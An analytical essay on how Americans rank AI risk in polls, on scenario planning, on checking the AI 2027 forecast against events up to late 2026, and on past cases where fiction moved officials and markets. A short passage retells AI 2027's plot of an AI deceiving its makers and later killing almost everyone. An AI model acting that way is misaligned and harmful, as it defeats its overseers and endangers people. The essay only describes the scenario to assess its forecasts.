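Many people who fear extinction do not treat AI as a political priority. In the survey that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. That is

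25 / 27 ≈ 93%

of those who expected extinction. The remaining two percentage points make up only about a third of the 6% who did prioritise AI, so most of the voters who cared most about AI did not expect it to cause extinction. They may have been thinking about jobs, children or data centres.

The title of Jain's article says that these voters "don't care", which overstates their answers. Someone who cannot pay for medical treatment has good reason to put healthcare first, whatever they think about the distant future. They may also think that politicians can do nothing about AI. But politicians respond to what decides votes, so they have less reason to act on a fear that voters rank third or tenth.

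In 2023, YouGov found that more Americans were worried about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction than about AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

How salient an issue appears, meaning how high people rank it among the problems they care about, depends heavily on how pollsters measure it. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In September 2026, only 1% gave an answer about the advancement of computers or technology, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Two October polls before the congressional elections, one by AP-NORC and one by Gallup, instead asked people about particular issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026)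 reports on both, and UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* gives further results from the Gallup poll.

| Question | AI or technology | Climate | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, in people's own words (September) | 1% | 1% | 31% |
| Extremely important to their vote (Gallup, October) | 30% (data centres) | 29% | 50% |
| Among the most important issues for their vote (AP-NORC, October) | 35% | not reported | 85% |

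Almost nobody names the environment unprompted, yet 29% call climate change extremely important when an interviewer mentions it. Prompted questions also let people choose many issues. In the AP-NORC poll, the shares for the economy, the cost of living, healthcare, the Iran war and AI add up to 337%, so the average respondent chose more than three of these five. The 35% who chose AI were therefore making a fairly weak commitment.

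*AI 2027* predicts that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the most important problem in response to Gallup's open question in 2027, even after AI systems have become advanced hackers. AI Futures Project defended this figure to a critic who expected more public anger, arguing that companies would keep the most frightening abilities secret and that the poll's results are hard to shift even for problems that worry many people, such as climate change.

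The latest figure is well below the forecast. Gallup's technology category stood at less than 0.5% from May to July 2026 and at 1% in August and September. The category covers all technology, so the share for AI may be even lower, although Gallup may have counted complaints about AI taking jobs as unemployment. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in July. In a sample of that size, 1% is about 12 people and 4% is about 48. A change from five people to 12 could easily be due to chance.

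Gallup began its September interviews on the first of the month, so some people probably answered before the warnings. A serious incident in 2027 could still prove the forecast too low. But the events of 2026 have so far supported its main point, that an AI system can break into a company without many Americans deciding that AI is the country's biggest problem.

### Whether the worry lasted

No pollster appears to have published a repeat of YouGov's extinction question between October and early December 2026. In October, AP-NORC and Gallup asked people what would decide their votes, but neither had a comparable figure for AI from before September. Their results show that AI was far from the top of voters' minds a few weeks after the warnings, but not whether fear of extinction had faded. Americans thought about nuclear war more often for only a few weeks after *The Day After* aired, so the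 autumn's worry may have been just as brief, which YouGov could check by asking its question again.

### Trust and action

People have to rely on others for protection from AI, and few trust the companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Most Reuters/Ipsos respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, but Fox News found that voters had little confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Many Americans therefore support rules without expecting them to work. Witte thought this combination of threat and low efficacy would lead people to avoid the subject.

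None of these polls counted letters, donations or other actions, but politicians may still respond to what people say they want. AI companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments with Trump, two days after Quinnipiac finished its interviews, though calls for a slowdown from the companies' leaders may have mattered more than any poll.

Opposition to data centres is easier to turn into action. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 72% of Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their community. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at the university, said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Residents can speak at a planning meeting and later see whether the data centre is built. But most residents who object are probably thinking about noise, water and electricity bills, and a company that loses one site can train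 the same system elsewhere.

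## Written scenarios checked against events

Scenario writers often give dates and figures that can be checked later, which film-makers rarely do. Besides the forecast about Gallup's poll, *AI 2027* included forecasts of company revenues, test scores and the pace of AI research. Many of these can now be compared with events, and older scenarios have a record going back more than half a century.

### Several futures at once

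In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, began writing out step by step how a nuclear war might start and continue. He took the word "scenario" from the film industry. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener began with a "surprise-free" future in which existing trends continued, then varied it to produce alternatives. They also listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had experts check the list. They judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely overall, but about 80% of those on computers and communications.

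Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s, turned the idea into a method for managers. His team first separated what was already settled from what was still open. Wack's example of a settled outcome was the flood that follows downstream within days of heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges. The planners then picked the open questions that mattered most to Shell, combined different answers to them into a few consistent stories, and asked managers how their plans would fare in each.

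The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its AI scenarios in a similar way. It drew on morphological analysis, in which researchers list the main uncertainties, write down possible answers to each and discard combinations that contradict themselves. Four uncertainties with three answers each give 81 combinations, so much of the work is choosing a handful that differ in useful ways. CFG also borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see how the others answered and then revise their answers. CFG argues that AI changes too quickly for historical comparisons to help much, and doesn't present its approach as one that others could copy everywhere.

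A set of contrasting scenarios is hard to score for accuracy. If AI progress speeds up in one, levels off in another and meets tough regulation in a third, almost any outcome will resemble at least one of them. The set clearly fails only if events fall outside all of its scenarios. Otherwise, it is fairer to judge the set by whether it led people to make better plans.

### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

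Shell's scenarios owe much of their fame to the oil crisis of 1973. In 1972, Wack's team told the company's directors that oil could stay cheap and plentiful only if several unlikely things happened together. Some producing countries already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising output. The team expected a disruption around 1975, when an agreement on prices was due for renegotiation. It came in October 1973, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours and Arab producers cut supplies. By January 1974 the price had roughly quadrupled.

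Wack's team had therefore identified much of the mechanism behind the shock, but not its trigger or date. Saying that Shell predicted the shock overstates what it did, because it also presented a future with cheap oil. James Akins, an oil expert at the US State Department, also warned of a crisis in an April 1973 *Foreign Affairs* article subtitled "This Time the Wolf Is Here".

The best-known account of Shell's success is also Wack's own, published in 1985, when he knew how events had turned out. The historian Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), treats the scenarios less as forecasts than as Shell's attempt to influence how people thought about the future of oil. Wack himself complained that many managers had heard the scenarios without changing how they thought. A more modest claim still holds, that some people at Shell had thought through a future of scarce and expensive oil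 before it arrived. That may have helped them respond, but nobody can know how Shell would have responded without the scenarios.

### A single story written forward

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would most plausibly happen next. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research. By early 2027 the systems can do all of its programming, and within months they surpass its human researchers. After signs emerge that the latest system is deceiving its makers, a committee has to decide whether to slow down.

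The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and the AI waits until 2030, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes the other ending as better for humanity but nearly as dramatic in its pace.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they drew partly on trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback. An important trend was in the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. They extended it to estimate when AI could do a programmer's whole job. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the scenario also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which participants play the decision-makers in a simulated crisis.

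The published version of the exercise takes four hours and begins in April 2027 of the story. AI Futures Project chose that point because it was the last one that felt close to a robust prediction. Later events depend much more on what governments and companies decide. The exercises always include cyberattacks, sometimes include an invasion of Taiwan, and in a few cases end in a world war. Writers can use them to find moves they had overlooked, but not to estimate how often real leaders would make those moves.

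Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027, including Gary Marcus, who became one of its harshest critics. The project also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. Outside forecasters at FutureSearch worked through the same models and concluded that progress would be slower because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The project therefore received informed disagreement before publication, though someone who read only the story would see just one forecast.

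### The assumed speed-up

The story depends most heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project estimated that full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without this help and about a year with it. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, objected that almost every part of the research would have to speed up for this to work. Engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. Suppose 95% of the work becomes 100 times faster and the remaining 5% doesn't speed up at all. The hundred years then shrink to

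100 × (0.05 + 0.95 / 100) ≈ 6 years

so one stubborn twentieth of the work makes the explosion six times slower.

In reply, the project endorsed the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that once AI systems are better than the best human researchers at everything, no task is left that only people can do. Greenblatt accepted that computing power could still hold research back, but thought that much better researchers would get far more out of each experiment. This answers Newman for the later part of the story, but is less helpful for the earlier period, when AI systems write excellent code while people still choose the experiments.

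Another critic, Peter Johnson, attacked the arithmetic. One of the project's models assumed that growth in time horizons would accelerate so sharply that the starting point hardly mattered. He joked that it would produce human-level AI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The project admitted that it had built this part quickly and crudely, but said a separate model had influenced its views more.

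### The essay that came before

Many readers took *AI 2027* seriously because of Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he described the next five years of AI year by year. He foresaw training runs costing over $100 million, American controls on chip exports, and systems that work through problems in written steps. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judged that a reader who didn't notice the date could mistake the essay for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so his judgment isn't independent.

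The essay was less accurate about how society would react. Kokotajlo expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into hostile ideological territories. Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author as conceding that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

Kokotajlo has warned that the accuracy of the 2021 essay is a limited guide to how accurate *AI 2027* will be. He said the essay mostly extended ordinary trends, as *AI 2027* does for about two years before its intelligence explosion begins. He would regard it as a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the essay looks now.

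Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, has bet that *AI 2027* will not prove as accurate as the essay by April 2028. He pays $800 if it does and receives $100 if it doesn't, so on average he gains only if the chance of it proving as accurate is below 100 / 900, or about 11%.

### Grades for the first year

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the story's first months with events. It concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

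| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The headline figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The project averaged by category instead, which gave a lower figure.

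Category averages can mislead too. Revenue and valuation together scored 80%, although revenue was ahead of the forecast. The speed-up that AI gives to software research scored 17%. Some readers took this to mean that AI was giving 17% of the predicted help. An author replied to Second Thoughts that the figure measured the pace of change, and that it was low mainly because the team now thought AI had been helping less at the start.

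Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI makes research 20% faster today and will make it 50% faster by the end of the year. At the end of the year the true figure is 25%, and the forecaster learns that it was only 5% at the start. The speed-up grew by 20 percentage points, two-thirds of the 30 forecast. But measured from the mistaken starting point of 20%, it grew by only 5 points, about 17% of the forecast growth.

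Time horizons were even harder to grade because the project had published a graph with an error in it. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the underlying model. The 0.66 figure is the fairer grade for what the project told the public in April 2025, while the 1.04 figure is a better test of its reasoning.

*AI 2027*'s error on SWE-bench was not unusual. Participants in the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about half, a larger error than *AI 2027* made on revenue.

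The project judged that its descriptive passages had held up well. AI agents that could order a meal or book a trip did appear in 2025 and struggled to find users, while coding agents caught on quickly. The project acknowledged one possible miss. It had predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them, but the chatbot Grok later began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had prompted it.

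### Moving dates

At 65% of the forecast pace, events that take two years in the story would take about three. The project calculated that the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slowed as it expected.

Its own forecasts had already moved further than that. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models had. Newspapers reported that the forecasters had changed their minds, and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on *The Guardian*, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates.

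| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that surpasses human AI researchers | 2027 |

The April 2026 change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project's list of posts includes another update, from November, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, moved his expected date for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

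Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, and the project explained its changes in public. Still, its forecast dates moved by years in one direction and then back within 12 months, which suggests that they depend heavily on the latest few measurements. People who saw only the January 2026 headline would have had a very different idea of the danger from those who saw only the November one.

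### Evidence from late 2026

The November change came mainly from an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews at the company. METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that this would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

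The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's 1.9 looks like the same number, but it measures how fast Anthropic's models improve, which also depends on computing power. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it raises the overall pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Suppose, for illustration, that software research normally produces half of all progress and larger computers the other half, and that only the research has sped up. Then

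0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.44 = 1.72

and software research would be running at about 2.4 times its old speed, ahead of the forecast. The answer depends on the assumed half, so "five months ahead" is much less exact than it sounds.

Anthropic's staff reported even larger gains. In informal polls and interviews described by The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), people using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of half the work and the other half had not sped up, the overall pace would rise by a factor of only

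1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.8

which is close to what METR measured. People may also exaggerate how much a tool helps them. In METR's earlier randomised trial with open-source programmers, tasks took longer when participants could use the AI tools of early 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The investigation also covered only one company. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration,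 but companies also spend money on staff and experiments.

Naam's strongest evidence is the length of the tasks that AI completes inside AI companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for faulty or ambiguous tasks. *AI 2027* expected tasks more than 100 times as long. A hundredfold increase is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years if task lengths doubled every four months. But the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal figures grew far more slowly than the scenario's from June to October.

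Naam and METR could both be right. Researchers can work much faster with an assistant that often fails at half-hour tasks if they notice the failures and give it many things to try. METR was told that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from this kind of assistance, with signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. The late-2026 evidence therefore supports the story's early claim that AI would speed up AI research, but counts against the picture of AI agents already doing months of work without supervision.

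It is harder to tell whether the loop in which AI improves AI will sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculated that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to do so. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it as having little confidence in that assessment. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. AI Futures Project had warned in February that time horizons would become harder to measure. Anyone grading the scenario's decisive year may therefore have less exact data than was available for 2025.

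### Whether a missed date matters

Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction and dismissed its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense. It does read like a thriller, partly because Alexander rewrote it in a more engaging style. Unlike a novel, though, it made predictions that can be checked against events, and Kokotajlo and colleagues got a benchmark score wrong. Marcus's label fits the later chapters better, because their events come with no comparable figures that anyone can check yet.

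Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, made a narrower complaint in November 2025, after Kokotajlo said that progress seemed slower than in the story. He argued that if you call something *AI 2027* and within months think 2030 is more likely, you should change the name.

In response to such complaints, the authors said that when they published the story, it was already faster than their median forecasts, the dates by which they thought the event was as likely as not to happen. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. According to Astral Codex Ten, they kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because rewriting the story would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as a fast scenario, quicker than about 80% of the futures they considered possible.

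A story made of likely steps will usually be too fast, because it leaves out delays that are individually unlikely. AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None is likely enough to go into the story, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. This is a sound reason for the median to fall later than the story. It is also a reason to put the median in the title, or at least next to it, because few people who hear of *AI 2027* will read a supplement on its probabilities.

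The central claim is that progress will speed up enormously once AI can do nearly all of the programming and research at an AI company. If AI still can't do that work when 2027 ends, the claim will be untested rather than refuted. The claim would be wrong if AI could do the work and progress hardly sped up, whatever the year. Shell's planners missed the date of the oil shock by about two years, but their analysis of the producing countries was still useful.

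Authors can avoid admitting that a forecast failed by moving its date, but a bet sets a fixed deadline. Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, has bet the project $100 that AI will not reach the story's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and the two sides have named a judge. If he wins, the milestone will have missed the story's date of March 2027 by at least 21 months, though some of the authors' later forecasts allowed for a delay that long. Such a delay would not disprove the mechanism the story describes, but it would give people less reason to prepare for it urgently.

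### Order, mechanism and missing events

The order of events is often easier to test than their dates. In *AI 2027*, AI transforms programming before other research, and companies use it to speed up their own work before it transforms the wider economy. Events up to late 2026 fit this order. This is only weak evidence for the scenario's ending, because many people who doubt an intelligence explosion would have predicted the same beginning. Naam and Kokotajlo both expect very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but they disagree about what happens once AI systems do most of the research, so their disagreement can't be resolved until then.

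The story's clearest mistake so far concerns the race between companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented a leading company to avoid naming a real one, and put its rivals several months behind. Max Harms, an AI researcher and novelist, objected soon after publication that several companies would compete closely. The project answered that most industries have a leader and that even a short lead would matter during an intelligence explosion. When the project graded its own forecasts, it judged that the lead had shrunk to two months at most. One reader asked how it could grade the lead without naming the company.

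This affects the scenario's plot as well as its score. The story depends on a committee that oversees OpenBrain, which can slow down because it is ahead. When rivals are only weeks behind, one company's restraint achieves little unless the others join in. Dario Amodei addressed his 2026 call for a slowdown to all the leading companies, and several backed it, though Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. *AI 2027* has no such scene, so a reader who had prepared for its version of events would have been watching one company's committee instead of the response across companies.

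A single story will always leave out things like this, because it can follow only one path. A set of contrasting futures can include both a close race and a runaway leader, but it is much harder to prove wrong. Planners could use both, taking the range of possible events from the set and the dated, checkable claims from the single story.

In July 2026 the project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which starts much like *AI 2027* but has the United States make only good choices, including an agreement with China on regulating AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander calls it a wish list and not a prediction. Critics can't judge the plan by whether it comes true, because governments may ignore it. They can still check whether each step would work if governments tried it, and whether China would accept the terms the plan assumes.

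## Historical cases in which fiction moved officials and markets

Polls and experiments measure how stories affect large groups, but a story can also change policy by reaching one person with the power to act. Several presidents and ministers were familiar with popular stories about future disasters, and some later changed policy. Judging whether a story contributed to the change requires looking at what they said at the time, what changed afterwards and what else could have caused it.

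### Invasion stories and German spies

George Chesney, an army engineer, published *The Battle of Dorking* anonymously in *Blackwood's Magazine* in May 1871, a few months after German armies had defeated France. In the story, an old man tells his grandchildren how a German-speaking army landed in England and routed the poorly trained volunteers he had served with. It sold tens of thousands of copies as a pamphlet and began a fashion for invasion stories that lasted until 1914.

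Chesney wanted a better-organised army. The prime minister, William Gladstone, responded in a speech that September by warning his audience against alarmism, which he thought would cost them money. His government had put its main army reform bill before Parliament in February, three months before the story appeared. Gladstone knew of the story, but it is hard to find a policy that came from it.

The thriller writer William Le Queux had more influence. In 1906 the *Daily Mail* serialised his novel *The Invasion of 1910*, and the paper's owner had the fictional German army's route pass through towns where he hoped to sell more copies. In *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), Le Queux claimed that 5,000 German agents were already working in Britain. Readers wrote to him about suspicious waiters, barbers and tourists, and he passed their letters to a friend, James Edmonds, who ran counter-espionage at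 the War Office.

That year a government committee under the war secretary, Richard Haldane, investigated foreign espionage. Edmonds told it that reports of German spying had risen from five in 1907 to 47 in 1908, with another 24 in the first three months of 1909. Most came from members of the public. The committee decided that Germany had an extensive spy system in Britain and recommended a Secret Service Bureau, which opened in October 1909 and later became MI5 and MI6.

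The rising number of reports was poor evidence of spying, because spy stories can produce reports without any spies. Suppose a million people read such stories in a year, and one in 20,000 of them mistakes an innocent foreigner for a spy and writes in. The War Office would receive

1,000,000 / 20,000 = 50

reports, about as many as Edmonds counted in 1908. The German navy did have a few agents watching British ports, but the German army had no network preparing for an invasion. Fiction had therefore helped point the new bureau at a largely imaginary enemy.

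Le Queux was only one reason for the bureau. Britain and Germany were also racing to build battleships, and British officials wanted to spy on Germany. Half the bureau took on that job. Without the spy scare, officials might have set up a similar organisation with a more accurate idea of the threat it faced.

The Admiralty was more careful with *The Riddle of the Sands*, Erskine Childers's 1903 novel about a secret German plan to invade from the Frisian coast. Its intelligence staff studied the plan and concluded that the coast was too shallow, and its roads and railways too poor, to support an invasion.

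### WarGames and computer security

In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on its opening weekend, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. MEL Magazine dates his best-known comment on the film to 8 June, when he described the plot to cabinet members and congressmen, none of whom had seen it.

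The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) reports that Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Officials spent 15 months on memos and studies, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers and communications.

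In this case, the steps from film to policy are unusually well documented. But New America and MEL Magazine both rely on Kaplan's book, published 33 years after the event, so they do not independently confirm his account.

Computer experts had worried about such break-ins since the 1960s. One of them, the RAND engineer Willis Ware, advised the screenwriters of *WarGames*, so the film brought President Reagan a warning that specialists had already given. In the summer of 1983, young hackers from Milwaukee broke into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, which would have put the subject on the government's agenda even without the film. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* adds that members of Congress watched clips of the film at hearings on computer security. The film probably made the government act sooner, but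 both the problem and a solution were already known.

The directive gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting computers across the government. Many in Congress disliked giving a spy agency so much power over civilian systems, and a 1987 law took much of that power away. A film can prompt a president to ask about a danger, but agencies with their own interests will usually draft the policy that follows.

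*WarGames* is also a film about AI, in which a military computer that has replaced human officers at the missile controls cannot tell a game from a war. Vessey's answer and the directive dealt with the break-in, which specialists in 1983 knew how to investigate. No comparable directive addressed the runaway machine, which is closer to what people now fear from AI.

### The Day After and the 1987 treaty

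*The Day After* hardly changed ordinary viewers' opinions, but Tristan Harris and others credit it with influencing Reagan, who saw it at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his diary entry for 10 October 1983, Reagan called it "very effective" and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles.

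In the same diary entry, he concluded that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". Having a deterrent was already his policy, although someone who wanted fewer weapons could agree with the aim of preventing nuclear war. Gizmodo notes that he mentioned the film in two diary entries and argues that he thought it supported his tough approach to the Soviet Union.

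The order of events also makes the treaty difficult to credit to the film:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes that both sides give up these missiles |
| April 1982 | Reagan says in a radio address that a nuclear war must never be fought |
| October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film; three days later the Soviet Union leaves the missile talks |
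| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes power |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

The treaty's central idea was therefore two years older than the film. The Soviet Union left the talks because America was about to place new missiles in Western Europe, according to a note to Reagan's diary entry for 23 November. Reagan did not cancel the missiles. The biggest change between the failed talks and the treaty was that a new Soviet leader was willing to make concessions that earlier ones had refused.

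The film could still have changed how Reagan felt about nuclear war, and so how hard he worked for an agreement. In January 1984 he gave a notably friendlier speech about the Soviet Union. But he had other reasons to be alarmed the previous autumn. A note to his diary entry for 18 November records a briefing by Vessey and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and Reagan later recalled being shaken by a briefing on America's nuclear war plans. Soviet leaders had also reacted nervously to a NATO exercise that November. Reagan's diary doesn't provide enough evidence to separate the film's effect from the effects of these events.

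According to a popular story, Reagan sent Nicholas Meyer, the director of *The Day After*, a telegram saying that the film had played a part in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Meyer later said there was no such telegram. Reagan's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. It shows that the film upset him, but not that he changed his policy.

### Mission: Impossible and the 2023 AI order

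In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order* that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched with him and said that if Biden had not already been concerned, he saw "plenty more to worry about".

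Reed's "if" matters because Biden was already concerned about AI. He met civil society groups about it in San Francisco in June, before the film reached cinemas. His cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and his science advisers discussed it at two more. The order also built on voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made.

Biden had also seen fake images of himself and heard software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien connect these demonstrations to the order's measures on labelling AI-made content. The Entity also imitates a character's voice, so the film may have reinforced the demonstrations, but the order's main contents all have a simpler explanation. Biden was already working on AI, and without a record of what he said after the film, or a draft that changed the following week, the anecdote doesn't establish that the film influenced the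 order.

### The vice president and AI 2027

In May 2025 *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance in Rome and asked him about the dangers of AI. Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", according to the transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. He did not name the paper, but it was almost certainly *AI 2027*, a scenario Douthat had recently interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about.

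Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. People who hoped the scenario would win support for a pause could call this a failure, though others could call it a success that the vice president discussed a pause at all, since Washington usually focuses on developing new technology faster than China.

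His other answers suggest that he had not adopted the scenario's view of the future. He expected AI to make workers more productive, as cash machines had done for bank tellers, and accepted Douthat's description of this change as fairly slow. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots and about cyberattacks on bank accounts. *AI 2027* includes cyberattacks, but his worry about them may have come from the briefings a vice president would receive, many of which covered the subject.

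Vance has continued to warn about AI. In May 2026 he told Air Force graduates that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. National Catholic Register's *Vance, Echoing Pope Leo's Encyclical, Says Decisions About Life and Death* (2026) reports that he was agreeing with the Pope. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) covers further comments he made in a conversation about faith, family and technology. His religion explains these concerns at least as well as *AI 2027* does. The scenario clearly reached him, but there is no sign that it changed a decision.

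### The Citrini scenario and share prices

Investors can react to a story within hours, and their reaction is visible in share prices. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, as summarised in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies cut more jobs. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38%. The story describes an economic crisis and does not involve mass deaths or extinction.

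The S&P 500 fell by 1% the next day, and news organisations disagreed about why. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) blamed the scenario, with tariffs as a further factor. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) blamed President Trump's new 15% tariffs and continued selling of shares in companies that AI might harm, and did not mention Citrini.

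Falls in individual shares give some support to both explanations. According to heise online's *Nervous stock markets*, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, KKR and Blackstone all appeared in the scenario and all lost value. But IBM, which did not appear in it, fell 13% on its worst day since 2000. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* links that fall to a new Anthropic tool for COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use.

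Investors were already nervous before Citrini published. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it did after Citrini published, again because of fears about companies that AI might undercut (Fortune, 2026). Earlier that month the AI executive Matt Shumer had published an essay telling office workers to be afraid, which drew 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

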